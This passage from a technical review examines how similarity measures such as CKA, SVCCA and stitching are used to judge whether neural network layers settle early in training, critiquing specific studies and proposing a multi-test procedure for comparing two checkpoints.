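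The local result also has weaknesses. In BLOOMZ at mid depth, the direction of the trend in both mKNN and CKA depended on how the researchers treated a few large values. The original preprocessing, which caps extreme activations and scales each vector to unit length, gave a trend of 0.84 for mKNN and 0.70 for CKA. Without the cap, the trends were −0.92 and −1.00.

Nearest-neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. With ten neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384, because an input's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger set and matching them requires finer agreement. Pairs of Pythia-410M models trained from different seeds lost almost none of their overlap. Increasing the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of inputs kept the scores of the vision and language pairs nearly stable.

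Checkpoints from one run have the same width and depth, so biases from width and depth can't by themselves create a trend over training. CKA's chance level can still change during training if the participation ratio changes. The width and depth biases matter more for claims that larger models settle earlier or more completely than smaller ones, because these claims compare models of different widths and depths.

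### Choosing by the question

In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) suggest first deciding which changes should not count, then choosing a measure that is unaffected by exactly those changes and detects all others. For example, in word embeddings whose axes stand for scales such as "bright" to "dark", a rotation changes the meaning of every axis, so a measure unaffected by rotation would be a poor choice. For two checkpoints, the decision depends on whether the claim is about individual neurons, the arrangement of the inputs in the representation space, or the information that a later layer could recover.

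| Measure | Question it answers | Change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Do the inputs keep the same overall layout, mainly along the highest-variance directions? | Replacement of many low-variance directions |
| CCA, untruncated | Can a linear map recover the same patterns from both layers? | Growth or shrinkage of any direction |
| SVCCA | Do the directions that survive truncation match, each counting equally? | Changes in the discarded directions |
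| PWCCA | Can the other layer reproduce the directions that account for most of one layer's activations? | Growth of a direction that both layers contain |
| Procrustes distance | How much difference remains after the best rotation? | Neurons swapping roles |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Do the same inputs remain closest to each other? | Changes in distance that preserve each input's neighbours |
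| Direct subtraction | Do the same neurons respond in the same way? | None in the activations, but it also counts changes for which the next layer has compensated |

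## What studies of representations settling early in training measured

Most evidence that representations settle early comes from plots of similarity between checkpoints. The similarity measure is one source of error in these plots. The choice of reference checkpoint, the learning rate and the spacing between checkpoints would make the plots misleading even if the measure were perfect.

### How to read a curve of similarity over training

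Since a curve of similarity to the final checkpoint always ends at 1, a layer that never settles makes a useful comparison. Suppose a layer's activations start near zero and every training step adds a random change, unrelated to earlier ones and proportional in size to the learning rate. If all directions have equal variance and there are enough inputs, CKA between step t and the final step T is the share of the final variance that has built up by step t:

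$$\mathrm{CKA}(X_t,X_T)\approx\frac{\sum_{s\le t}\eta_s^2}{\sum_{s\le T}\eta_s^2}$$

Here η_s is the learning rate at step s. Mean CCA is the square root of this value. The table gives CKA under three learning-rate schedules.

| Share of training completed | Constant rate | Rate falls linearly to zero | Rate falls to zero along a cosine curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
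| 50% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Nothing draws this layer towards its final state, but with a cosine schedule its CKA with that state reaches 0.50 after a fifth of training and 0.92 halfway through. The scores would be higher if the activations didn't start near zero, because the starting activations remain part of the sum. In studies that use the starting model as the reference, such as *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, the curves have to begin at 1 rather than end there.

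A falling learning rate slows change in every layer, so a flat similarity curve late in training is weak evidence that a layer has finished learning. But layers usually share one learning rate schedule, so the schedule alone doesn't explain why one layer's curve rises before another's.

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints avoids relying on a fixed endpoint but can miss gradual change. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centered Gram matrices, each treated as a vector, so a CKA of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. If the Gram matrix rotates by that angle in the same direction during each interval, after eleven intervals it has rotated about 89 degrees and its CKA with the first checkpoint is about 0.01.

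| CKA between neighbours | Angle | Intervals that can bring CKA close to zero | CKA after the same number of unrelated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 11 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 35 | 0.97 |
| 0.9999 | 0.8° | 111 | 0.99 |

A layer changes this fast if its variance shifts steadily from one set of directions to an unrelated set. The single neuron described earlier took 18 intervals because its Gram matrix followed a less direct path. The last column applies when each interval brings in directions unrelated to all earlier ones, so the CKA values multiply. Pythia has 143 intervals between its evenly spaced checkpoints, so a layer could change completely even if all neighbouring checkpoints had a CKA of 0.9999.

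### Whether lower layers settle first

The claim that networks settle from the bottom up comes from *SVCCA*. Raghu and colleagues trained two networks to classify CIFAR-10 images, a plain convolutional network and a residual network, whose blocks add their outputs to their inputs. They compared all the layers of each network at 0%, 35%, 75% and 100% of training with all the layers of the finished network. They used SVCCA's usual mean correlation as the score, although the heatmaps' colour scale is labelled "weighted". Apart from the very top layers, layers nearer the input approached their final state first. Raghu and colleagues reported that lower layers also learned first in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. Only two of the four heatmaps fall between the start and the end of training, so they can show the order in which layers settled but only roughly when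 each one did.

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found that the lower layer of a language model with two recurrent layers converged slightly after the upper one. They trained the model for 50 epochs on more than 227 million tokens of Wikipedia text. After each epoch, they ran it on a test corpus and computed its SVCCA similarity to the final model, with the usual 99% threshold. Raghu and colleagues had seen lower layers converge faster in a five-layer recurrent model, and Saphra and Lopez suggest that their own much larger training set explains the difference. One epoch was already a lot of training, so a phase in which the lower layer converged faster could have ended before their first comparison.

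Saphra and Lopez also compared the model at each epoch with the final state of a second model trained on the same data from different starting weights. This similarity levelled off near 0.64, which means that much of what the layers converged to was specific to the training run.

Saphra and Lopez also trained separate networks to predict grammatical, semantic and topic labels for the next word, then measured how similar the language model's layers were to those networks. In the lower recurrent layer, similarity to all of them fell at first and rose later. Saphra and Lopez interpret the fall as the loss of simple features that the layer had initially shared with every task. If so, some of the earliest structure in that layer did not last, although similarity to another network is only indirect evidence about particular features.

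Their probes gave fairly stable results throughout training, while SVCCA and the model's prediction error changed substantially. They conclude that probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns. However, the results could also be explained if the information the probes detected was available after one epoch and later training mainly changed other parts of the representation.

In *Tending Towards Stability*, Martinez, Lesci and Buttery used CKA to compare checkpoints of five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used checkpoints from step 0, ten steps between 1 and 512, steps 1,000 and 3,000, and then every 10,000 steps until the last checkpoint at step 143,000. The inputs were the last batch of training data. They compared what each attention and feed-forward sublayer adds to the residual stream, rather than the residual stream itself.

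After 20% of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had an average CKA with its final checkpoint of 0.8 for feed-forward sublayers and 0.7 for attention sublayers. The average was around 0.5 in the two smallest models. Lower layers converged faster in models of every size, and in larger models more of the upper layers also converged early. Martinez and colleagues describe nearly all layers of the larger models as stable within the first 20% of training.

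A layer can still change considerably after its CKA reaches 0.8. If it has equal variance in all directions, training could still replace a fifth of them. In another analysis, Martinez and colleagues counted a layer as converging early if its CKA reached 0.45 within the first 10% of training. By the same calculation, training could still replace more than half of the directions in a layer at that threshold.

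That analysis linked early convergence to the effective rank of a layer's weights, a measure of how many dimensions the weights substantially use. For attention sublayers, the correlation ranged from 0.73 in the largest model to 1.00 in the two smallest, but for feed-forward sublayers in the largest model it was only 0.11. The smallest model has six layers, so if three of them converged early and three had a high effective rank, the two groups would match perfectly by chance one time in 20. Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

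Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, trained a residual network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) with a constant learning rate instead of a falling one. Training lasted 4,000 epochs and continued long after the networks had fitted nearly all the training labels. For each layer, they computed CKA between all pairs of sampled epochs, instead of comparing each epoch with a single reference checkpoint. They used 2,048 CIFAR-10 test images in batches of 512.

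The vision transformer's layers changed in sync, with no bottom-up order, while the residual network's layers changed at different times. Sharon and Dar attribute the synchrony to skip connections, which carry activations past each block. But residual networks also have skip connections, and Sharon and Dar did not test their explanation by removing these connections from either network.

Sharon and Dar's CKA heatmaps contain blocks of epochs with similar representations, separated by periods of faster change. Random drift at a constant learning rate would instead give a CKA equal to the ratio of the two epochs, which looks like a band of constant width on their logarithmic time axis. The blocks are therefore evidence that the pace of change varied. It is less certain that a block boundary marks when the network starts memorizing unusual images, because Sharon and Dar placed that transition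 by hand, using the same heatmaps.

The first layer of the residual network shows that a high CKA can be misleading. The layer had very high CKA with itself throughout training, but also with untrained layers, including some whose starting weights came from outside that run. Late in training with Adam, its CKA with the untrained layer was close to 1.

Sharon and Dar trained a linear probe at each sampled epoch to check whether the first layer had really changed so little. They then measured how often the probes from two epochs assigned the same class to a point, using 2,500 points on each of 500 planes through triples of training images. This agreement varied over a wider range than CKA did, which they take as evidence that task-related features changed substantially. Some of the disagreement may come from randomness in training the probes, and most of the points are blends of images instead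 of real photographs. CKA also suggested a return towards random representations at the end of training, but the probes indicated that this return was temporary.

### Which layers change in later training

Other studies measure which layers of a trained network change when it is trained on something new. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers on one task and then on a second, which usually lowers accuracy on the first. One pair of tasks split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two sets of five. Another pair used the same broad CIFAR-100 categories but different kinds of images within them. For three network designs, they used CKA to compare each layer before and after training on the second task. Lower layers remained similar, while upper layers changed considerably.

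Two experiments on the weights supported this. The first froze the lowest layers during the second task, which had little effect on accuracy on that task, so those layers did not need to change. The second reset blocks of layers to their weights from the end of the first task. Resetting the highest layers recovered much more accuracy on the first task than resetting the lowest layers. The old upper layers could therefore still use the output of the updated lower layers, which is stronger evidence of functional stability than CKA alone.

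But a large change in an upper layer doesn't always cause forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues constructed an example in which upper layers change by an arbitrary amount without reducing performance on the first task. Their results are also about layers that had already finished training on one task, so they are not evidence about how early in that training the lower layers settled.

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) cites a similar result for language models. Merchant and colleagues (2020) used CKA to show that fine-tuning BERT on a task mainly changes its top layers.

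*PRISM* (2026) used CKA to compare three newer language models, including Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H, as base models, after mid-training (an additional stage between pretraining and final tuning), and after reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The study averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of each text and compared consecutive stages, using 20 random samples of 100 texts from a set of 200. CKA between the models before and after reinforcement learning was above 0.998 in every layer, for all three models and all three types of text.

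Mid-training changed the representations more, and the size of the change depended on the inputs. In a 40-layer model, CKA was lowest in the last layer, at about 0.63 on mathematics problems and 0.89 on Wikipedia and general web text. A researcher who tested only general text would have underestimated the change.

The samples were small, and averaging over tokens can hide changes in how individual words are represented. But the same method gave a score of 0.63 after mid-training, so it doesn't force every score close to 1. The reinforcement learning result is good evidence that the overall arrangement of the texts' representations stayed nearly the same, but weaker evidence that all the features were preserved, because changes in low-variance directions barely affect CKA.

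### Structure that looks fixed after 15% of training

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small six-layer transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models were given random identification numbers and the answers, but not the coordinates. A linear probe could still eventually read the coordinates from the activations in every task that a model managed to learn on its own. Park reports that the representations were essentially fixed in the first 15% or so of training, while accuracy continued to rise.

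This conclusion rests on plots of the leading principal components for three tasks, judged by eye. The plots show six checkpoints:

| Training step | Share of training |
|---|---|
| 8,204 | 2.5% |
| 24,612 | 7.5% |
| 49,224 | 15.0% |
| 123,060 | 37.5% |
| 188,692 | 57.5% |
| 328,146 | 100% |

The 15% figure matches the third checkpoint, and the next checkpoint is at 37.5%. Even if the plots capture all of the change, they can't show when it ended more precisely than the checkpoint spacing allows.

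The plots probably don't capture all of the change in the representations. Each city's representation, taken from the fifth layer, has 256 dimensions, and the plots show only the two or three with the highest variance. Changes in the others would be invisible unless they affected the leading components. Small movements within a plot are also hard to see. The map is 3,600 units wide, so if a plot reproduced it exactly, a city that moved by 1% of the width would shift by 36 units, which matters for a task with answers such as 769.

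Accuracy kept rising, so something in the models was still changing, possibly the layer above, the unplotted dimensions or the exact positions of the cities. The probes could also miss changes, because a probe that explains 99% of the variance in the coordinates (an R² of 0.99) still has typical errors of a tenth of the coordinates' standard deviation. Park used CKA to compare finished models but not checkpoints of the same model.

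The learning rate probably doesn't explain the early settling. It decreased linearly, so if it ended at zero, it was still at about 85% of its peak after 15% of training. At that point, a randomly drifting layer would have had a CKA of only 0.39 with its final state. The plots are therefore reasonable evidence that the broad arrangement of the cities formed early and lasted, but not that the whole representation stopped changing.

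A CKA plot can also level off when it compares layers within each checkpoint rather than across checkpoints. *TGO-II* (Kapil and Upla, 2026) tracked CKA and SVCCA over 100 epochs of training a ViT-Small/16 vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes. Each score compared two layers within the same checkpoint. Both scores fell quickly and then levelled off, which shows only that the similarity between the layers had stabilized. The layers themselves can keep changing while this happens, as Nguyen and colleagues' heatmaps showed.

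Networks with different weights can also have almost the same heatmap of CKA between layers. *Logic Before Language* (2026) computed CKA between all pairs of layers within each of several language models trained from three seeds, using checkpoints after 10 billion tokens. The heatmaps had an average correlation above 0.99 between seeds. A stable heatmap is therefore poor evidence that any particular layer has reached its final state.

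Kapil and Upla interpret the falling scores as growing specialization of the layers. This may be right, but CKA would also fall if a high-variance component common to all layers became less dominant. Their results come from one network and 1,000 images. The CKA formula in the paper also contains an error. As printed, it simplifies to

$$\frac{\lVert H_i^{\top}H_j\rVert_F}{\lVert H_i^{\top}H_i\rVert_F}$$

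where H_i and H_j are the activations of two layers. This value doubles when all activations in the second layer double, although Kapil and Upla describe their score as unaffected by scale. It may be only a misprint, but the curves need a check against the code before anyone relies on them.

### Which errors could explain each claim

The table lists the most relevant errors that could produce or exaggerate each result, and whether the researchers ruled them out.

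| Study | Claim | Possible error | Effect on the result | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SVCCA* | Lower layers settle first | Lower layers resemble their final state before training | Lower layers look settled too early | No, although the heatmap at 0% gives a baseline |
| *SVCCA* | Lower layers settle first | Weak, drifting directions count as much as strong ones | Layers with many weak directions look settled too late | No |
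| Saphra and Lopez | The lower recurrent layer settles slightly later | Weak, drifting directions count as much as strong ones | The lower layer could look settled too late | No |
| *Tending Towards Stability* | Larger models settle within 20% of training | The learning rate falls, and its peak is lower in larger models | Larger models could look settled too early | No |
| *Tending Towards Stability* | Lower layers settle first | Repeated tokens give similar Gram matrices without learning | Lower layers look settled too early | No, although step 0 gives a baseline |
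| Sharon and Dar | The first ResNet layer changes little under CKA | Random layers preserve the arrangement of the inputs | The layer looks too stable | No, their own tests exposed this error |
| Sharon and Dar | Vision transformer layers change together | Skip connections carry the same dominant component through many layers | The layers look too synchronized | Partly, with probes |
| Ramasesh and colleagues | Lower layers stay stable during a second task | CKA misses changes in low-variance directions | Lower layers look too stable | Largely, by resetting layers |
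| *PRISM* | Reinforcement learning preserves the representation | CKA misses changes in low-variance directions | The model looks too stable | No |
| Park | Structure is fixed after about 15% of training | The plots show two or three directions at six checkpoints | The structure looks too stable | No |
| Kapil and Upla | Layers specialize, then level off | A shared high-variance component becomes less dominant | Layers could look more specialized than they are | No |

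The head start of lower layers affects the bottom-up claim most directly. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) gives an idea of its size. It used about 20,000 activations on the same real data to compare models pretrained on different sets of synthetic database tables.

| Pair of training sets | Average CKA, lower six blocks | Average CKA, upper six blocks |
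|---|---|---|
| GRDM and RelDiff | 0.944 | 0.824 |
| PluRel and RelDiff | 0.944 | 0.810 |
| GRDM and PluRel | 0.938 | 0.718 |

Models trained on different data had a CKA of about 0.94 in their lower blocks, so a similar score between two checkpoints of one run would be weak evidence that those blocks had settled on anything specific to that run. The upper blocks had lower scores, so the same difference between lower and upper layers can appear even when the comparison is not over time.

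A fairer way to test which layer settles first is to compare what fraction of the distance from its starting score to 1 each layer has covered. Suppose a lower layer rises from 0.80 to 0.90 in the first fifth of training and an upper layer rises from 0.10 to 0.60. The lower layer has the higher score, but it has covered 50% of its distance to 1, compared with 56% for the upper layer. Raghu and colleagues and Martinez and colleagues recorded scores at the start of training, but they based their conclusions on the uncorrected curves and heatmaps. Lower layers may well settle first in their networks, but this correction could weaken or reverse that result.

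The learning rate also matters for Pythia, because all the models used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate during training. The smallest models scored about 0.5 after 20% of training, the same as the randomly drifting layer would. The largest model's scores of 0.7 and 0.8 suggest more than random drift with a falling learning rate, unless the starting activations still made up much of the final representation.

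That exception matters when comparing model sizes, because the peak learning rate was 0.001 in the 70-million-parameter model and 0.00016 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. If smaller updates left more of the starting activations in place, CKA with the final checkpoint would be higher throughout training. The table extends the earlier calculation to a layer that doesn't start near zero, again with random changes and a cosine schedule that ends at zero.

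| Variance added by training, relative to the starting variance | CKA at step 0 | CKA after 20% of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The two values in the last column are close to those of the smallest and largest Pythia models, even though neither layer in this calculation ever settles. The scores at step 0 would help distinguish this explanation from real early convergence. A lower learning rate doesn't necessarily mean smaller changes in the activations, because each neuron in a wider layer sums contributions from more weights. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that size itself makes layers settle earlier.

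Massive activations are less of a concern in *Tending Towards Stability* than in a study of the residual stream, because a sublayer's output includes them only if that sublayer writes or removes them. The artificial jump in CKA soon after step 1,000 should therefore affect only a few of the curves.

Outlying tokens may help explain why *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* found high CKA in Pythia after only 4% of training, much earlier than Martinez and colleagues did. Differences in activations, texts or model sizes could also explain the gap. Computing both kinds of curve on the same texts, with and without first tokens, would distinguish between these explanations.

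## How to test stability between checkpoints

A high similarity score is only indirect evidence that a layer has stopped changing, because the score depends on which directions have the most variance and which inputs the researcher chose. Researchers can also test stability without a similarity score by freezing a layer, moving it into another checkpoint, training probes on it or following individual features through training.

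### Freezing layers during training

Freezing a layer's weights should make no difference once the layer has reached its final state. In *SVCCA*, Raghu and colleagues based a training method, Freeze Training, on this idea. They froze the layers of a convolutional network one after another, from the input upwards, at evenly spaced times. In a ten-layer network, this schedule freezes the first layer after 10% of training and the fifth halfway through, and it skips 45% of all layer updates. In a residual network, they froze whole blocks in the same way.

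Raghu and colleagues report that freezing layers improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in curves averaged over ten runs. They compare the effect to early stopping with a different stopping point for each layer.

The experiment is good evidence that lower layers don't need the later part of training, but not that they stop changing when they aren't frozen. Freezing a layer that had already stopped changing wouldn't affect accuracy, so the improvement suggests that some layers in the ordinary runs were still changing, in ways that didn't help on new images.

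The layers above a frozen layer keep training, so they can adapt to whatever it outputs. A useful control would freeze the lower layers at their random starting weights. If that network did almost as well as one with lower layers frozen after 10% of training, the second network's success would be weak evidence that those layers had learned anything by then.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, ran a related experiment that varied the amount of data instead of training time. They trained a residual network, ResNet-18, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and froze its first three and last three layers, about half the total. They then trained the remaining layers on the full training set, and the network came within 2% of the original's accuracy. The layers that needed little data were at both ends of the network, which doesn't fit a simple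 bottom-up order.

### Stitching one checkpoint to another

Stitching joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small trainable map. Both networks stay frozen, and only the map learns. For lower layers from network B and upper layers from network A, joined after layer ℓ, the stitching penalty is

$$\min_{s}\ \mathcal L\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le\ell}\big)-\mathcal L(A)$$

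where s is the map and the loss is usually the error rate on test images. The penalty is in units of accuracy, so it is easier to interpret than the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and 0.8. It can also be negative, if B's lower layers are better than A's own.

For image networks, Bansal and colleagues used a map that applies the same linear transformation at every pixel position. Joining networks of the same design trained from different seeds gave a penalty of at most 3 percentage points at every layer, although their CKA varied widely and could be as low as 0. The penalty was high when the lower layers came from an untrained network, especially when the join was near the output, so the map alone couldn't make up for untrained layers.

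Bansal and colleagues also stitched together checkpoints of a ResNet-18, joining the lower layers from epochs 40, 80 and 160 to the upper layers from epoch 80. The lower layers from epoch 160 worked in the epoch 80 network and improved its performance. The researchers conclude that representations from late in training remain compatible with earlier ones and that lower layers converge faster.

Layers can change between checkpoints and still be compatible. If layers from epoch 160 improve a network from epoch 80, they must have learned something useful in between. The experiment can't show what happened before epoch 40, its earliest checkpoint.

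Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared stitching with CKA more directly. They stitched a trained network to itself, starting with a map that changed nothing, and then trained the map to lower CKA while keeping the network's performance. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy stayed essentially the same. For comparison, separately trained residual networks had an average CKA of 0.92 after stitching. A drop in CKA between two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the upper layers can no longer use the representation.

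### When unlike layers can be stitched

A low stitching penalty doesn't guarantee that two representations are alike. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitching small residual networks could give high accuracy even when the two layers were far apart in depth, as long as the layer supplying the activations came later in its network than the layer it replaced. They suggest that the map produces activations that differ from those the upper layers normally receive but lead to similar answers.

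*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) makes the same criticism of maps trained on the task. Such maps can produce activations far outside the range that the upper layers normally receive, and the stitched network can still perform well. The resulting similarity measure then fails the basic check of identifying corresponding layers in two networks of the same design. Consistent with this, Csiszárik and colleagues found that as they trained a map on the task, the stitched network improved, but CKA between the mapped activations and the activations these replaced went down.

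*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* therefore favours direct matching, which fits the map to the activations and uses the task only to test the result. This test is stricter, but layers that contain the necessary information can still fail it. In experiments by Csiszárik and colleagues, maps fitted by least squares worked well at many layers but made performance collapse at others. Least squares prioritises high-variance directions. When they limited the maps to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, maps trained on the task beat least-squares maps of the same size, so the highest-variance directions were not the ones that mattered most for the task.

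Failure can also come from how the map is trained. Klabunde and colleagues note that the map's design, its placement and the randomness in its training all affect the result. Csiszárik and colleagues trained maps from 50 random starting points and from 50 least-squares solutions. Some of the maps with random starting points got stuck at poor solutions, while those that started from least-squares solutions did consistently well.

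Two checkpoints of one run allow a simpler test, because their neurons correspond. A researcher can replace the later checkpoint's lower layers with the earlier checkpoint's, without a map between them. This rarely works for separately trained networks. When Csiszárik and colleagues tried it with residual networks trained separately on CIFAR-10, the average cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, was 4.69, worse than the 2.30 from giving all ten classes equal probability.

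Trying several maps, from none to the most flexible, shows what kind of change took place:

| Map between the checkpoints | What success shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | The later upper layers can use the earlier activations as they are | Changes that those upper layers ignore |
| Rotation fitted to the activations | The upper layers can use the earlier layout after a rotation | Changes of the neurons that carry each pattern |
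| Linear map fitted to the activations | The earlier layer contains what the upper layers need, in a form that a linear map can recover | Changes of scale and mixing |
| Linear map trained on the task | The upper layers can solve the task with some linear function of the earlier layer | A switch to a quite different representation |

### Fixed and retrained probes

A fall in accuracy between two checkpoints doesn't show that a layer has lost information. Csiszárik and colleagues cite a study by Mirzadeh and colleagues (2021) in which networks learned several tasks in sequence, and CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks fell drastically. CKA may have missed a change in the layer, or changes in the layers above it may have caused the fall in accuracy.

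Researchers can separate these explanations by training a new probe for the old task on the layer at each checkpoint. If the new probe does as well as those from earlier checkpoints, the layer still contains the information, and the loss of accuracy comes from how later layers use it. In that case, the network has forgotten less than its accuracy suggests. The resetting experiment by Ramasesh and colleagues also suggested that the loss comes from later layers.

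Retraining the probe at every checkpoint can hide a change in how the layer encodes the information. To detect this, the researcher can train a probe at one checkpoint and apply it unchanged at another:

| Probe trained at the later checkpoint | Probe carried over from the earlier one | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The information is in much the same form |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The information is still there, in a different form |
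| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | A linear probe can no longer find the information |

The middle case can be harmless if the later weights have changed to match, as in the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied.

Probes test only the labels the researcher thought of, and a probe may detect information the network doesn't use. They are also a poor fit for lower layers. Bansal and colleagues point out that a linear probe can't separate the classes well there even if the layer works perfectly, because the separation depends mostly on the layers above. Fitting a probe to the network before training gives a baseline for how much of the accuracy comes from the inputs alone.

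### Following individual features

None of these tests shows which features a layer kept. One way to find out is to train a sparse autoencoder at each checkpoint and match the features. But *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that this matching is error-prone, because even changing the random seed partly changes the features.

A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, using a middle layer of each model. For an input x with activations a at checkpoint θ, the basic model is

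$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta}W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\theta}\,a^{\theta}(x)+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat a^{\theta}(x)=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\theta}\,f(x)+b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\theta}$$

The feature activations f(x) are the same for every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own decoder, which turns the features back into that checkpoint's activations. Each feature therefore has a separate vector at each checkpoint. The vector's length measures how strongly the feature is present, and its direction shows where the feature lies in the layer's activation space. Training penalizes unnecessary features, which pushes the length towards zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent.

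To check this reading, Ge and colleagues trained probes to detect when each feature was active. The longer a feature's vector was at a checkpoint, the smaller the probe's error, with an average correlation of −0.87.

There were two main groups of features. Some were present in the random starting network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Others began to form mainly around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and peaked at various later points. Most of the features that formed during training lasted more than 60% of the checkpoints.

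The 60% figure is stronger than it looks for features that formed at step 1,000. Twenty of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 10,000, so a feature that appears at step 1,000 and lasts until the end is present at 21 of them, or 66%. It can be missing from at most one of those 21 and still exceed 60%. The measure is less useful for later features, since one that appears at step 47,000 can't exceed 25% even if it lasts until the end.

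Most features also changed direction sharply around step 1,000, with their vectors before and after nearly orthogonal. After that they rotated gradually, and their final directions still resembled those from soon after step 1,000. The sharp turn may partly be an artefact, because these statistics describe features that formed during training. Their vectors were very short before step 1,000, so their directions then had little meaning.

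In the two lowest layers of Pythia-160M, most features were already present in the untrained network. If those layers look stable between checkpoints, much of what stays the same may not have been learned during training.

Ge and colleagues don't report how many features vanish overall, and such a count would be hard to interpret. They found three features that responded to long repeated passages, each present during a different period of training. With a larger crosscoder, the same concept split into even more features, although almost exactly one of them was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000. A researcher who counted these features separately would see several vanish, even though the concept had persisted with a slightly different pattern of activity.

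*Crosscoding Through Time* measures whether a feature matters for a task, not only whether it is present. It estimates how much removing the feature would harm the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect verb form, then divides the size of that effect at each checkpoint by the sum of the sizes at all the checkpoints compared. A feature that scores 0, 1 and 0 at three checkpoints matters only at the second.

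In Pythia-1B, accuracy on these verbs rose above 90% by 4 billion tokens, about 1.4% of training, and then stayed level even though some of the features the model relied on changed. Many of the 100 most important features were shared between that checkpoint and the final one, but many others mattered at only one of the two. For example, a detector of compound nouns mattered only at 4 billion tokens, while a detector of prepositions mattered almost only at the end.

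These scores can change when a feature stays in the layer but later layers stop relying on it. They are also computed from gradient-based estimates of the effects, which don't guarantee causation, and from only one grammatical task. Crosscoders miss whatever they fail to reconstruct, as well as changes that occur between the chosen checkpoints.

### A procedure for two checkpoints

Each of these tests can miss changes that another would catch, so a claim of stability needs a combination of them. The order below starts with the tests that are easiest to run.

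1. State the claim. A stable layer can mean that the same neurons respond in the same way, that the inputs keep their layout, that the same information is recoverable, that particular features survive or that later layers can still use the output. The claim should also name the steps between which it holds.

2. Fix the inputs and token positions before computing any score. Every checkpoint should process the same texts with the same tokenizer settings, and the activations should come from the same point in the network. In a language model, it is best to compute the scores with and without the first token of each text. A claim about a particular ability needs its own set of inputs.

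3. Inspect the variances and the outliers at both checkpoints. The share of variance on the largest component, the participation ratio and the norm of every row show whether a few directions or inputs can determine CKA. If they can, the score needs a second calculation without them, using the same exclusions at both checkpoints.

4. Compute debiased CKA on enough inputs. In the demo code that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) published with their paper, one example compares 10 random neurons with a noisy copy of themselves on 100 inputs. The true CKA is 0.50, the ordinary estimate is 0.56 and the debiased one is 0.51. The code notes that the debiased form can still have some bias, so doubling the number of inputs is a useful check.

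5. Add the Procrustes overlap and compare the components one by one. For each principal component of the earlier checkpoint, fit a linear regression from the later activations on half of the inputs and measure the explained variance (R²) on the other half. Reversing the roles finds components that are new. Using more than one measure is sensible because none is best everywhere. When Islam and colleagues ran the six tests from *ReSi* with additional measures, CKA with a Gaussian kernel did best on text, while their own neighbour-based measure did best on images.

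6. Subtract one checkpoint's activations from the other's, neuron by neuron. Doing this before centering also catches a shift that is the same for every input. If the difference is large but the Procrustes overlap is close to 1, the layer has rotated, and the layers above must have changed with it to keep the same output.

7. Set a floor and a ceiling. For the floor, compare the later checkpoint with the untrained network, and also with a shuffled copy of the earlier checkpoint's rows, the kind of control that Murphy and colleagues used for brain data. For the ceiling, compare the final checkpoints of two runs with different seeds. Repeating everything on other samples of text shows how much each score varies with the inputs.

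8. Report similarity between neighbouring checkpoints as well as across the whole period, because a high score across the whole period can hide a temporary change in between. The learning rate at each checkpoint belongs in the same plot.

9. Finish with a functional test that matches the claim. Swapping the earlier lower layers into the later model tests whether the upper layers can still use them. Probes test whether particular information survives, and crosscoders test whether particular features do.

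### A layer with a CKA of 0.98

Suppose a middle layer of a language model has a CKA of 0.98 between steps 20,000 and 140,000, measured on 10,000 tokens that exclude the first token of each sequence. At both steps, one component has variance 140 and 400 others have variance 1 each. The large component has 26% of the total variance but gets nearly all the weight in CKA.

Two very different changes would give this score. In the first, every component drifts slightly, and its values at the two steps correlate at 0.99. In the second, the large component stays exactly the same, but unrelated components replace all 400 small ones. The table assumes that debiasing and held-out inputs have removed chance similarity.

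| Measurement | Slight drift everywhere | Small components replaced |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| CKA without the largest component | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Procrustes overlap | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Components recovered with an R² above 0.9 | 401 of 401 | 1 of 401 |
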